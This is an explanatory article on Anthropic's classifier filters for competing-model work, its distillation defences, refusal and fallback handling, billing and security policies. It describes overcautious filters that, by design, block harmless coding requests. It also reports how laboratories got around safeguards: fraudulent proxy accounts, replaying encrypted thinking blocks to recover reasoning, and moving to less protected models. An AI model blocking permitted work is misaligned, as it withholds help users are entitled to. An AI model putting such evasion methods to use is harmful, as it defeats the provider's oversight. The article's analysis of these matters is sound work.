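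Mowshowitz also partly defends Anthropic, noting that every AI company suppresses some of its models' outputs in ways that users can't see, usually through training. This is true, but training changes a model for everybody, so a developer can test it on a task and expect roughly the same ability on similar tasks later. The June safeguards applied only to some requests, so a developer could infer little from a good result on one task about how the model would do on the next.

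Anthropic's own practice is another argument against hiding the filters. It used visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, where attackers are just as motivated and misuse could do more immediate harm. If the extra protection from secrecy had justified the burden on honest users, the case for secrecy would have been at least as strong in those fields. Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards were quicker to release, which might justify using them temporarily but not keeping them once a visible filter was ready.

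The visible version of the filter is better even if it makes several times as many mistakes. Developers who can see that a request was wrongly blocked can reword it, use another model or complain to Anthropic, and they still have an answer from Opus in the meantime.

### What the filter covers now

Anthropic still gives distributed training and chip design as examples of restricted work, but its list now includes kernels for certain non-standard chips instead of pretraining pipelines. Since these are only examples, the change doesn't show that Anthropic now allows work on pretraining pipelines.

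The new example fits the national security argument. A country that makes its own AI chips needs fast low-level software for them, and a capable coding agent could help write it. Anthropic does not say which chips it considers non-standard. The filter probably does not apply to developers writing kernels for the most widely used graphics cards, but a developer adapting a model to an unusual processor may have to try the work to learn whether the filter applies.

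Anthropic introduced the filter to enforce the competing-use clause, but the two cover different things. A university group that builds free software for distributed training may not be competing with Anthropic, but its requests closely match what the filter is designed to detect. A startup that fine-tunes a small open-weight model to sell as a general chatbot is probably in breach of the clause, yet it may never send a request about large training runs or chip design. Anthropic's API documentation defines the category as requests that could help to develop competing AI models, which follows the contract more closely than the help page does.

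Anthropic has since extended the filter beyond the Fable line. It now applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and to Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. When the filter blocks a request to any of these models, Opus 5 answers instead. Opus 5 doesn't have this filter, so developers whose work keeps triggering it can choose Opus 5 from the start. Two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also have safety classifiers, but it is unclear whether they have this filter because the API documentation lists the possible categories for all these models together.

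Anthropic says that it matches safeguards to a model's capabilities, so the filter is likely to cover more models as its cheaper models improve. For Opus 5 and 5.5, the company also considers what it calls account trust signals when refining its classifiers, but it doesn't explain what these are. Two customers who send the same text might therefore get different results.

How much a developer loses through the fallback depends on the gap between the two models. The Fable 5 system card includes a test close to the restricted work, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, made the training about 70 times as fast on average. Opus 4.8, the fallback model in June, made it about 33 times as fast.

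That comparison probably overstates the difference in ability. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, and it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which reached about 51 times. A developer who told it to keep going might have recovered part of the gap. The test also used a small model, while the filter concerns systems for very large ones.

The fallback model has improved since June, so blocked developers, including those at rival laboratories, now get better answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated July 24, describes that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 with better agentic coding, though not more capable overall than Fable 5. The filter can therefore deny rival laboratories only the difference in capability between Opus 5 and the newest Fable model.

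In June Anthropic defended the restriction partly by saying that bans on building competing systems are standard across the industry. OpenAI and Google do have similar contract clauses, but that doesn't make a technical filter on the same subject standard. A provider can forbid competing models in its terms without screening requests for them, as Anthropic did for years before Fable 5. OpenAI's usage policies of November 2026 describe the forbidden work in more detail than Anthropic's clause, but a more detailed rule still has to be enforced.

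### Why a low block rate does not show accuracy

A low flag rate, such as Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of requests, does not show that a filter is precise, because it doesn't measure how many of the flags are correct. When the real targets are rare, even a tiny error rate on the other requests can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose developers send 1,000,000 requests, and 100 of them are the kind a filter is meant to catch. The filter catches 90% of those, which is 90 requests. It also wrongly flags 0.02% of the other 999,900, which is about 200. In total it flags about 290 requests, or 0.029%, and more than two-thirds of those flags are mistakes.

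A much more accurate filter could have the same block rate. If 300 of the million requests were real targets and the filter wrongly flagged only 0.002% of the rest, it would again flag about 290 requests, but only about 20 by mistake.

| Per 1,000,000 requests | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 300 |
| Targets caught (90%) | 90 | 270 |
| Rate of wrong flags among other requests | 0.02% | 0.002% |
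| Wrong flags | About 200 | About 20 |
| All flagged requests | About 290 | About 290 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 69% | 7% |

Now suppose the provider makes the first filter visible and widens it to resist probing, so that it wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent requests. It still catches 90 targets, but it also flags about 2,000 innocent requests. The filter flags only about one request in 500, but about 96% of those flags are wrong.

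These numbers are invented, and the real filter may be much better. Anthropic's public statements don't show whether it is. The company says on its help page that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development, and in its API documentation it refers to low volumes of false positives in the same categories. The first filter in the example could fit either description, because it makes only 200 mistakes in a million requests.

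In statistics, "false positive rate" normally means the share of innocent requests that a filter flags, which is 0.02% for the first filter. A developer who has just been blocked cares more about the share of flags that are wrong, which is 69%. Anthropic publishes neither rate for this category on those pages.

Anthropic could estimate the second number by having people check a sample of flagged requests, preferably after asking some of the users what they were working on. User reports are less reliable, since people who think a block was correct have little reason to report it.

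Requests that a filter should block but misses are harder to count. The first filter misses 10, among almost a million requests that it lets through. If reviewers read 10,000 of those at random, they would most likely find none of the 10. Anthropic could write its own test requests and see how many the filter catches, but this would test the filter only on kinds of forbidden work that Anthropic has already thought of, and a rival laboratory would be trying to come up with others.

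## Rules against training a model on another model's outputs

A rival laboratory that can't get Claude's help with its training infrastructure can still try to copy Claude's abilities by training its own model on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. Providers forbid this in their contracts and try to prevent it with technical measures, some of which also affect developers who don't plan to build a rival model.

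Distillation starts with a collection of prompts, for example 100,000 programming problems. The developers of the new model, called the student, send the prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and save its answers. They usually throw out the bad ones, such as programs that fail their tests, and train the student on the rest.

During training, the student predicts each saved answer one token at a time. If it gives the teacher's next token a probability of *p*, the training program records an error of −ln *p*, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.1 for 90%. The program adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total error, so the student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, even in reply to new prompts.

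AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. They can train the smaller model on the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the output token alone. Outsiders usually have only the text, so they want the most informative text they can get.

### Why reasoning and agent transcripts are worth more than answers

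Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the answer to a math problem is 42, a student model trained on the answer alone learns almost nothing about solving similar problems. The reasoning may be thousands of tokens long and show how the teacher model split up the problem, abandoned a bad approach and checked the result.

Agent transcripts are valuable for much the same reason. A bug fix may change only three lines, but the transcript also records which files the agent opened, what errors it ran into and how it responded to each.

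*DistillGuard*, a 2026 paper on defenses against distillation, measured how much a student model benefits from its teacher's reasoning. The researchers trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the outputs of the larger Qwen3-14B. The student scored 67.8% on a set of math problems when the training data included the teacher's reasoning and 31.4% when it did not. Removing the reasoning did not reduce the student's coding ability. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers, another possible defense, had little effect.

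Anthropic did find an effect on coding when it trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许超 (Xu Chao) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%.

The two coding results may differ because of the tests. *DistillGuard* used short, self-contained functions, where the finished code shows most of the method, while a repair to a large program depends on many decisions that the final code doesn't show. The report also doesn't give the score of Anthropic's second student before training, so it is unclear how much the student learned from the summaries. Still, 71.8% is a good score, so hiding the full reasoning probably makes copying less effective without preventing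 it.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the laboratories had gained access through proxy services, which resell it using large networks of fraudulent accounts.

According to a news report carried by Euronext, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June 10 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described campaigns by seven laboratories, including the four Anthropic had already named.

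| Laboratory | Accusation | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | See DeepSeek |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | See DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | June | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
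| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

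The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts can't be added. An exchange also isn't the same as a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning it had already collected.

The June figures show why such campaigns are hard to spot. If Alibaba had spread 28.8 million exchanges evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, each account would have sent about 26 a day, and a coding agent can send more than that on a single task. At the peak Anthropic reported in September, accounts averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, which is much harder to pass off as one person's work.

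Anthropic said that some laboratories got Claude's outputs less directly. It said that SenseTime, the seventh company, bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. If so, a developer who trained a model on supposed Kimi answers from Moonshot's service may have unknowingly trained it on Claude's outputs.

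Anthropic based its attributions on evidence such as internet addresses and request metadata, some of which it matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies confirmed parts of the February findings. Outsiders can't check most of this because the records are private, but other US providers have made similar accusations. TechInformed reported that OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo in February accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride". It also reported that Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

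Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. Z.ai did not immediately respond to reporters' questions in November about delays to its next model.

The US government had taken little direct action by the fall. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune in June that export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not responded to the allegations by adding the developers of Chinese open-weight models to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that the companies' own defenses could reduce the need for immediate intervention.

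Congress was considering limits on government use of Chinese models. One proposal in the Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies or models substantially derived from them, including through distillation. An American company could therefore lose military customers by training its model on a Chinese model's outputs.

A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Anthropic had argued in February that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, though the rule does not regulate distillation itself.

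### Hidden reasoning and coordinated accounts

Because a banned laboratory can return under false identities, Anthropic also tries to make each account less useful for copying.

Claude's API returns the model's full reasoning only in encrypted form, in a thinking block that the developer's program sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. A developer can also ask for a readable summary. Some laboratories got around the encryption by saving the thinking blocks and getting Claude to turn them back into text, often after changing the conversation around them.

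Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response, an API check that a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. On several of these models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so a laboratory can't simply move the blocks it has collected to a new account after a ban.

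Honest developers also edit earlier messages. Many agents replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary to save tokens, and some change the available tools halfway through a task. Developers may need to rewrite these programs. Until they do, they can have the API drop the affected thinking blocks, but Claude then works without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic has already made these changes to Claude Code.

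Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts. In one example it gave, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. The prompt looks ordinary on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest abuse. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing are further signs. When Anthropic sees signs of abuse, it can also require users to verify their identity.

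Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%, and describes the evidence as early. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the estimate could be too high if some distillers have become better at hiding.

Outside reporting gives some support to the claim that the defenses work. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation.

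Safeguards on one model can also lead distillers to use other models. Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu's employees turned instead to another US company's best model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which they considered less protected.

### How a "reasoning" field can trigger a block

Anthropic's API has a classifier category, "reasoning_extraction," for requests that Claude reproduce its internal reasoning in the text of its answer. Many developers make such requests without intending to copy the model.

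Suppose a company's program sorts customer emails by asking Claude to return JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, with a "reasoning" field followed by a "category" field. Developers adopted this layout because models without built-in reasoning often choose better if they write out their reasons first. The company can also read those reasons when an email ends up in the wrong category.

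According to Anthropic, a JSON field named "reasoning," "thinking" or "trace" is a common cause of these blocks. So are instructions to fill in a scratchpad before answering or to keep a running log of the model's reasoning. The wording may be in the system prompt (the application's standing instructions to the model) or in a tool's description, so a user may cause a block without asking for any reasoning.

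The email program closely resembles one of the methods that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, in which every request included a fixed instruction for Claude to write its reasoning inside text tags before the final answer. Single requests from the two senders might be hard for a classifier to tell apart.

Anthropic advises developers to ask for something more limited, such as a short explanation, the evidence for a result or a summary of the actions Claude took. The email program could ask for the category first and then for the sentence in the email that best supports it. If the company wants to see how Claude reached its decision, it can turn on summarized thinking and read the summary in the thinking block. Renaming the field may not be enough if the instructions still ask for the model's full reasoning.

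These blocks have no fallback to a weaker model. A fallback is reasonable in cybersecurity, where a weaker model can do less damage. It makes less sense for distillation, because most of the campaigns that Anthropic described were already aimed at Opus models.

Anthropic charges for each blocked attempt. If a reworded request also fails, the developer can contact support with the request's ID.

Zhou reported that Anthropic says the system's false positive rate is below 0.1%, but those errors are probably not spread evenly across developers. A program whose system prompt contains wording that triggers a block sends that wording with every request, so it may fail repeatedly, while most developers never see a block.

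### Small internal models and graders

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorization. Its usage policy is broader and forbids training on Claude's outputs at any scale without permission. A developer can therefore break the policy by training on a few hundred examples from one honestly registered account, without doing what Anthropic calls illicit distillation.

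A shop might have Claude write 5,000 imaginary customer complaints and use this synthetic data (training data that a model generates) to train a model that routes real complaints to the right department. Anthropic's guidance permits customers to train models that categorize content, but it is inconsistent about whether they may use Claude's answers as training targets. A classifier is also unlikely to block the shop's requests. It might block them if the shop also asked for Claude's reasoning to train the small model, even though the finished model would not compete with Claude.

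Grading is harder to classify because the student may never train on text written by the teacher. In reinforcement learning, a student model writes several answers to a question and a grader scores them. Training then makes the student more likely to write answers like those with high scores. When Claude is the grader, the student learns some of Claude's judgment from the scores alone.

Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers and had used the scores to train a model. Many developers also use a strong model to grade answers when they compare two versions of a chatbot, and their requests may be identical to DeepSeek's. A developer who uses the scores to pick the better chatbot is evaluating models, while one who feeds them into training is using Claude's outputs to train a model. OpenAI's November 2026 policy makes the same distinction.

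### Meta's limits on Claude Code and Codex

Code from a coding agent can end up in training data long after the job is finished. A company may want to train its own coding model on its software, some of which may have come from Claude Code or Codex.

In June 2026, The Information reported, based on internal guidelines, that Meta had strictly limited how engineers in its applied AI engineering division used both tools. One memo told teams to pause some tasks because the tools' output might get into Meta's training data, and warned that this could cause "serious escalations with partner companies."

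Meta was building a coding tool called MetaCode to replace Claude Code and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026). Its engineers still needed the outside tools, partly to help build the replacement. Training MetaCode on the agents' output could breach the contract rules on outputs, and using the agents to write MetaCode's own software could breach a competing-use clause even if none of that code became training data.

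Meta's caution makes sense, because breach of contract under US law generally does not depend on intent. An engineer who commits a function written by Claude may know nothing about a training run six months later, and the people preparing the training data may not know who or what wrote the function. Once a model has trained on millions of files, removing the effect of a few thousand is difficult and may require retraining it.

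A company can reduce the risk by labeling code from outside agents when engineers commit it and leaving those files out of later training data. This works less well once people have edited the code, since a single function may then contain lines from both an engineer and an agent. Smaller firms can run into the same problem if they fine-tune an open-weight model on their own software after a few years of using Claude Code, and many probably won't have recorded which lines the agent wrote.

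## What happens in an application when a request is refused

When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the API returns status code 200, which web services use to show that an exchange worked. Codes in the 400s mean that something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean that the server failed. Because a blocked request produces neither kind of error code, the developer's program has to check the reply itself to find out that it contains no answer.

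Besides the "refusal" stop reason, the reply usually includes a category and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic tells developers to show the explanation to users but not to build program logic on it, because the wording changes. The category can be empty.

| Category | Subject of the request | Fallback from Fable models | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Cyberattacks, such as writing malware | Opus 4.8 | No |
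| "bio" | Dangerous biology | Opus 5 | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Development of competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Claude's internal reasoning | None | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Other areas of the usage policy | Not listed | No |
| Empty | No named category | Not listed | No |

Many companies monitor their software by counting error codes, which misses refusals. If a coding tool sends 50,000 requests a day and the classifiers block 1,000 of them, the error rate stays at zero while 2% of requests go unanswered. A harness that doesn't check the stop reason may take the empty reply to mean that the agent has finished. In batch jobs, where a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later, the API labels a refused item "succeeded".

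Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and to set an alarm for when the gap between the two counts grows. Developers can also turn refusals into errors. Willison (2026) added an exception for refusals in *llm-anthropic 0.28*, a release of his software for using Claude through a command-line tool. An exception is hard to overlook because it stops a program unless the programmer has written code to handle it.

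Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about refusals by the model itself. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide published on launch day, that these refusals carry the same stop reason as a classifier block. Elsewhere, the company describes them as ordinary text. A program should therefore be ready to handle both.

OpenAI's API used a wider mix of signals in 2025. When a content filter cut off an answer, the reply listed "content_filter" as the reason for stopping. The model's own refusal could arrive in a separate "refusal" field, which a program could detect without interpreting the text. OpenAI sometimes rejected flagged prompts to its reasoning models with a 400 error, which ordinary error monitoring would catch.

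Google's Gemini API worked more like Anthropic's. When a prompt was blocked, the API returned a block reason instead of an answer. When a filter stopped an answer partway, the answer ended with a code such as "SAFETY". Google let developers adjust the thresholds for several kinds of harmful content. With either company, developers who wanted a different model to answer a blocked request had to program the retry themselves.

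### Three ways to retry

Anthropic's simplest option is server-side fallback, a setting that makes its servers retry the request. The developer can list up to three models for the API to try in order. Since July 24, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, developers can also let Anthropic choose the model based on the category of the block. Either way, the program receives a single reply with the name of the model that answered and a record of every attempt.

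Only a classifier block triggers this fallback, so it doesn't protect against outages. It can also fail when many requests need it at once, because the API returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit (the cap on how much it can send in a given time). The feature is still in beta and doesn't work for batch jobs or for Haiku 5.5.

The second option is middleware in Anthropic's software development kits, the code libraries developers use to call the API from languages such as Python. This layer of code runs between the application and the API. When it detects a refusal, it sends the request to the next model on the developer's list. The middleware works on every cloud platform that offers Claude, including those without server-side fallback.

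Developers can also write the retry themselves by checking for the stop reason and sending the same request to another model. This can be expensive because each model has its own prompt cache, where the provider stores text the model has already processed so that the next request can reuse it at a much lower price. After a switch to Opus, Opus has to process the whole conversation again.

Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a way to avoid this. The refusal can include a token, a string of characters that the developer's program sends back with the retry. Anthropic then charges as if the conversation had been on the second model from the start. The program has to use the token within five minutes and leave the messages, tools and instructions unchanged. The other two methods apply the credit automatically.

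The API has no account-wide switch for fallback. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers often forget to set fallback in code that builds its own requests, such as a "try again" button. Subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job, also need their own fallback settings. When a classifier blocks one subagent, only that subagent moves to the weaker model, so the finished software may contain work by both Fable and Opus.

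### Blocks in the middle of an answer

Applications often stream an answer, showing each piece as the model writes it. A classifier may therefore cut the answer off after the user has read part of it.

If the application is streaming, server-side fallback keeps the text already on the screen and Opus continues from it, with a marker in the reply showing where the models changed. If it isn't streaming, the API drops the partial answer and Opus starts over. Without fallback, only the partial answer remains, and an agent's may end with an incomplete tool call that the harness can't run.

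A block can also come after Claude has run a web search on Anthropic's servers. Retrying the whole request would repeat the search and the charge for it. The credit voucher avoids this by letting the second model continue from the partial response.

### An hour on the weaker model

For about an hour after a server-side fallback, the API sends requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered. The developer therefore doesn't pay for attempts that the classifiers would probably block again, since the text that caused the first block is still in the conversation.

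The disadvantage is that harmless steps also go to the weaker model. If one file causes a block, Opus may still be writing the tests and documentation an hour later. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so the API may try Fable again at any point. When a request goes directly to Opus, the reply contains no fallback marker, because no model declined the request. A company that counts only the markers will therefore underestimate how much of its work Opus does.

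Opus also has to continue without Fable's reasoning, because the API drops Fable 5.2's encrypted thinking blocks when a conversation moves to another model. Opus still has the files, tool results and visible messages, but these may not include Fable's reasons for rejecting an approach, so Opus may spend time trying it again.

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request switches the conversation to Opus by default, and it stays there until the conversation ends or the user changes the model back. Anthropic suggests editing the blocked message before returning to Fable. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead. This lets the user choose which model continues, but an unattended Claude Code session could sit idle until the user returns.

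### Why long agent sessions are more exposed

An agent sends many more requests than a person chatting, so a classifier has more chances to block a harmless one by mistake. If it wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, the chance of at least one mistaken block in a session of *n* harmless requests is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one mistaken block |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
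| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |

This calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, but they cluster in projects that contain security or biology material. Most long sessions are therefore less likely to include a mistake than the table suggests, and some are much more likely to.

Agents also collect text that the developer has never seen, from files, stored memory, search results and tools, and the classifiers check all of it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade a software library. The agent looks up the release notes, which describe a security flaw in the old version and include a sample attack. A classifier might then block the next request, although the developer asked only for an upgrade.

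The harness normally resends the conversation with every request, so the classifier processes the release notes each time until someone removes them. They are easy to remove if they were just added, but deleting them from further back changes the history before Fable's later thinking blocks, which can trigger the error that Anthropic introduced to counter distillation. Developers can avoid some of these problems by having a subagent read unfamiliar material and return a short summary, so the full text never enters the main conversation.

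### What a refusal costs

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests on its own API that it refused before Claude had produced any output. When Fable 5 came out a week later, these requests did not count against rate limits either.

On September 24 Anthropic resumed charging for early refusals in biology, frontier model development and extraction of reasoning. Early refusals in other categories are still free, but all refusals now count against rate limits. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and the output produced up to that point, whatever the category.

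Anthropic says it does this to disrupt "attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale." It chose the three categories because it measures few false positives in them.

Suppose a coding agent sends Fable 5.2 a request with 100,000 tokens of context. A classifier blocks it under "frontier_llm" before Fable writes anything, and Opus 5 then answers with 2,000 tokens. At Fable's price of $8 per million input tokens, the refusal costs $0.80. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so Opus adds $0.50 for the context and $0.05 for the answer. The total is $1.35.

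Caching greatly reduces this cost. If the whole context is already in Fable's cache, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read it, and the refusal costs two cents. Writing the context into Opus's own cache normally costs $6.25 per million tokens, but the fallback credit lowers this to the reading price of $0.50.

| | No caching | Context cached, with credit | Context cached, without credit |
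|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request to Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Context sent to Opus 5 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.625 |
| Answer from Opus 5 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| **Total** | **$1.35** | **$0.12** | **$0.695** |
| Cost if Fable had answered with 2,000 tokens | $0.88 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

With caching and the credit, the developer pays two cents more than Fable would have charged and gets an answer from a weaker model. Without caching, the refusal is the largest charge. If the agent took 30 more steps and tried Fable first each time, the extra refusals would cost at least $24, so it helps to keep the conversation on Opus.

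The charge probably does little to deter people who test the filters with short prompts. At Fable 5.2's price, 10,000 refused prompts of 500 tokens each cost $40. An honest developer who doesn't use caching would spend the same amount on 50 refusals with 100,000 tokens of context each. The charge matters more to someone who sends millions of long prompts, but the rate limits may slow them down more than the price does.

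### Evidence on false positives

Anthropic's launch estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions would be affected includes intended blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false positive rate. A session with one blocked request in 200 also counts the same as a session where every request is blocked.

Some users triggered the filters immediately. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* described a report by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported a fallback on the first turn of a Claude Code session. Claude Code can send project instructions with the user's first message, so material about diseases in those instructions might have triggered the biology filter before he asked for anything. The article's headline is misleading because Anthropic's 5% estimate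 covered blocks of every kind and was not specific to the word "Hello".

Anthropic then made the problem worse for programmers when it brought Fable 5 back on July 1, after the government order, with a new security classifier to stop a method of getting around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

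Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block certain requests that it considers probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If a developer's ordinary debugging request falls inside the margin, the block is a false positive, but the classifier is working as designed.

An August update to the biology filter reduced fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the rules that define restricted and permitted content, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. Users should see the largest difference on everyday health questions and schoolwork. Fable still passes professional work in fields such as virology and drug design to Opus.

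Security blocks became less frequent in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives from the newest cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much the classifier improved at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

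These changes have made the 5% estimate out of date, and the reported figures can't be combined into a new one. An 85% cut leaves 15 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks, but it doesn't show how many of those 15 are mistakes. The August and September figures concern biology and security, so they are little help in estimating how often the filter on frontier model development is wrong.

Anthropic says it uses feedback about mistaken blocks to narrow the filters. API customers can appeal more easily if their software saves the request's ID and category and records what the agent had just read, because the developer's own prompt may have nothing to do with the block.

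A report may improve a later version of the filter, but it won't help a job that is already running. Security and biology teams that keep getting blocked can apply to one of Anthropic's verification programs for looser limits. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists no such program for machine learning, so a developer who gets repeated "frontier_llm" blocks has two main options, which are to reword the request or use Opus 5.

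## Limits on security work and reverse engineering with coding agents

Most programmers do some security work by finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone misuse a program. Some also write exploits, which are code or inputs that take advantage of a flaw, to prove the flaw is real. Providers restrict this work through usage policies and filters, and the filters are often stricter than the policies.

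### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Its usage policy prohibits malware, unauthorized attacks, and looking for vulnerabilities or bypassing security controls, such as login systems, without authorization. It exempts lawful security research on systems that users own or have permission to test, as well as bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic added the section on computer attacks in September 2025, citing the risks of more capable agents.

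OpenAI addresses the same subject in one line, which forbids destroying, compromising or breaching "another's system or property" and gives abusive cyber activity as an example. The word "another's" means developers can test their own systems. A consultant who tests a client's server would have to argue that work done with permission is neither a breach nor abusive. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't explain whether this means tests of its own models, other people's systems, or both.

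Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates malware or disrupts other people's services. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

| Subject | OpenAI, November 20, 2026 | Anthropic, November 12, 2026 | Google, December 17, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Not named, but within the ban on abusive cyber activity | Forbidden | Forbidden |
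| Exploits and vulnerability research | Not named; attacks on another's system forbidden | Forbidden without the system owner's authorization | Not named; harm to others' services forbidden |
| Agents | Human review of high-stakes actions | Users answer for what their agents do | Not named; human supervision of some automated decisions |
| Reverse engineering of software | Not named, except to extract a model's protected reasoning | Not named | Not named |

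OpenAI's wording on cyber abuse is the same as in its policies of October 29, 2025, and its summary of the November changes doesn't mention the subject. The update did broaden the rule on human review, which matters for agents. The 2025 version required review when customers automated "high-stakes decisions" in areas such as critical infrastructure, medicine and employment. The new version refers to "actions," including transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or safety. For example, an agent that installs an update on a hospital's drug-dosing system is taking an action that could hurt someone, even though it may not be making a decision in the ordinary sense.

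OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what agentic features do on their behalf and for supervising those features in proportion to the possible consequences. Anthropic has a similar rule, and its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of what agents must not do, such as installing backdoors without authorization or overwhelming a server with traffic.

### Why the line is hard to draw

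Defenders and attackers both read code for mistakes and try to work out which ones matter. Their work may differ only when the attacker uses a flaw against someone else's system. Even a security patch can help an attacker, because it shows what was wrong with the old version.

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful work of this kind differ in who is doing it and under what authorization. An attacker can claim to own a server just as a developer who does own it can.

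If providers blocked all security work, defenders would have weaker tools. Like many security specialists, Anthropic thinks that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

Security work carries more risk with a coding agent than with a chatbot because the agent can carry out the steps it describes. Someone who asks a chatbot how to scan a network still has to run the scan, which takes some skill and leaves time to reconsider. A coding agent can run the scan, read the results and try an exploit before anyone has looked at its work.

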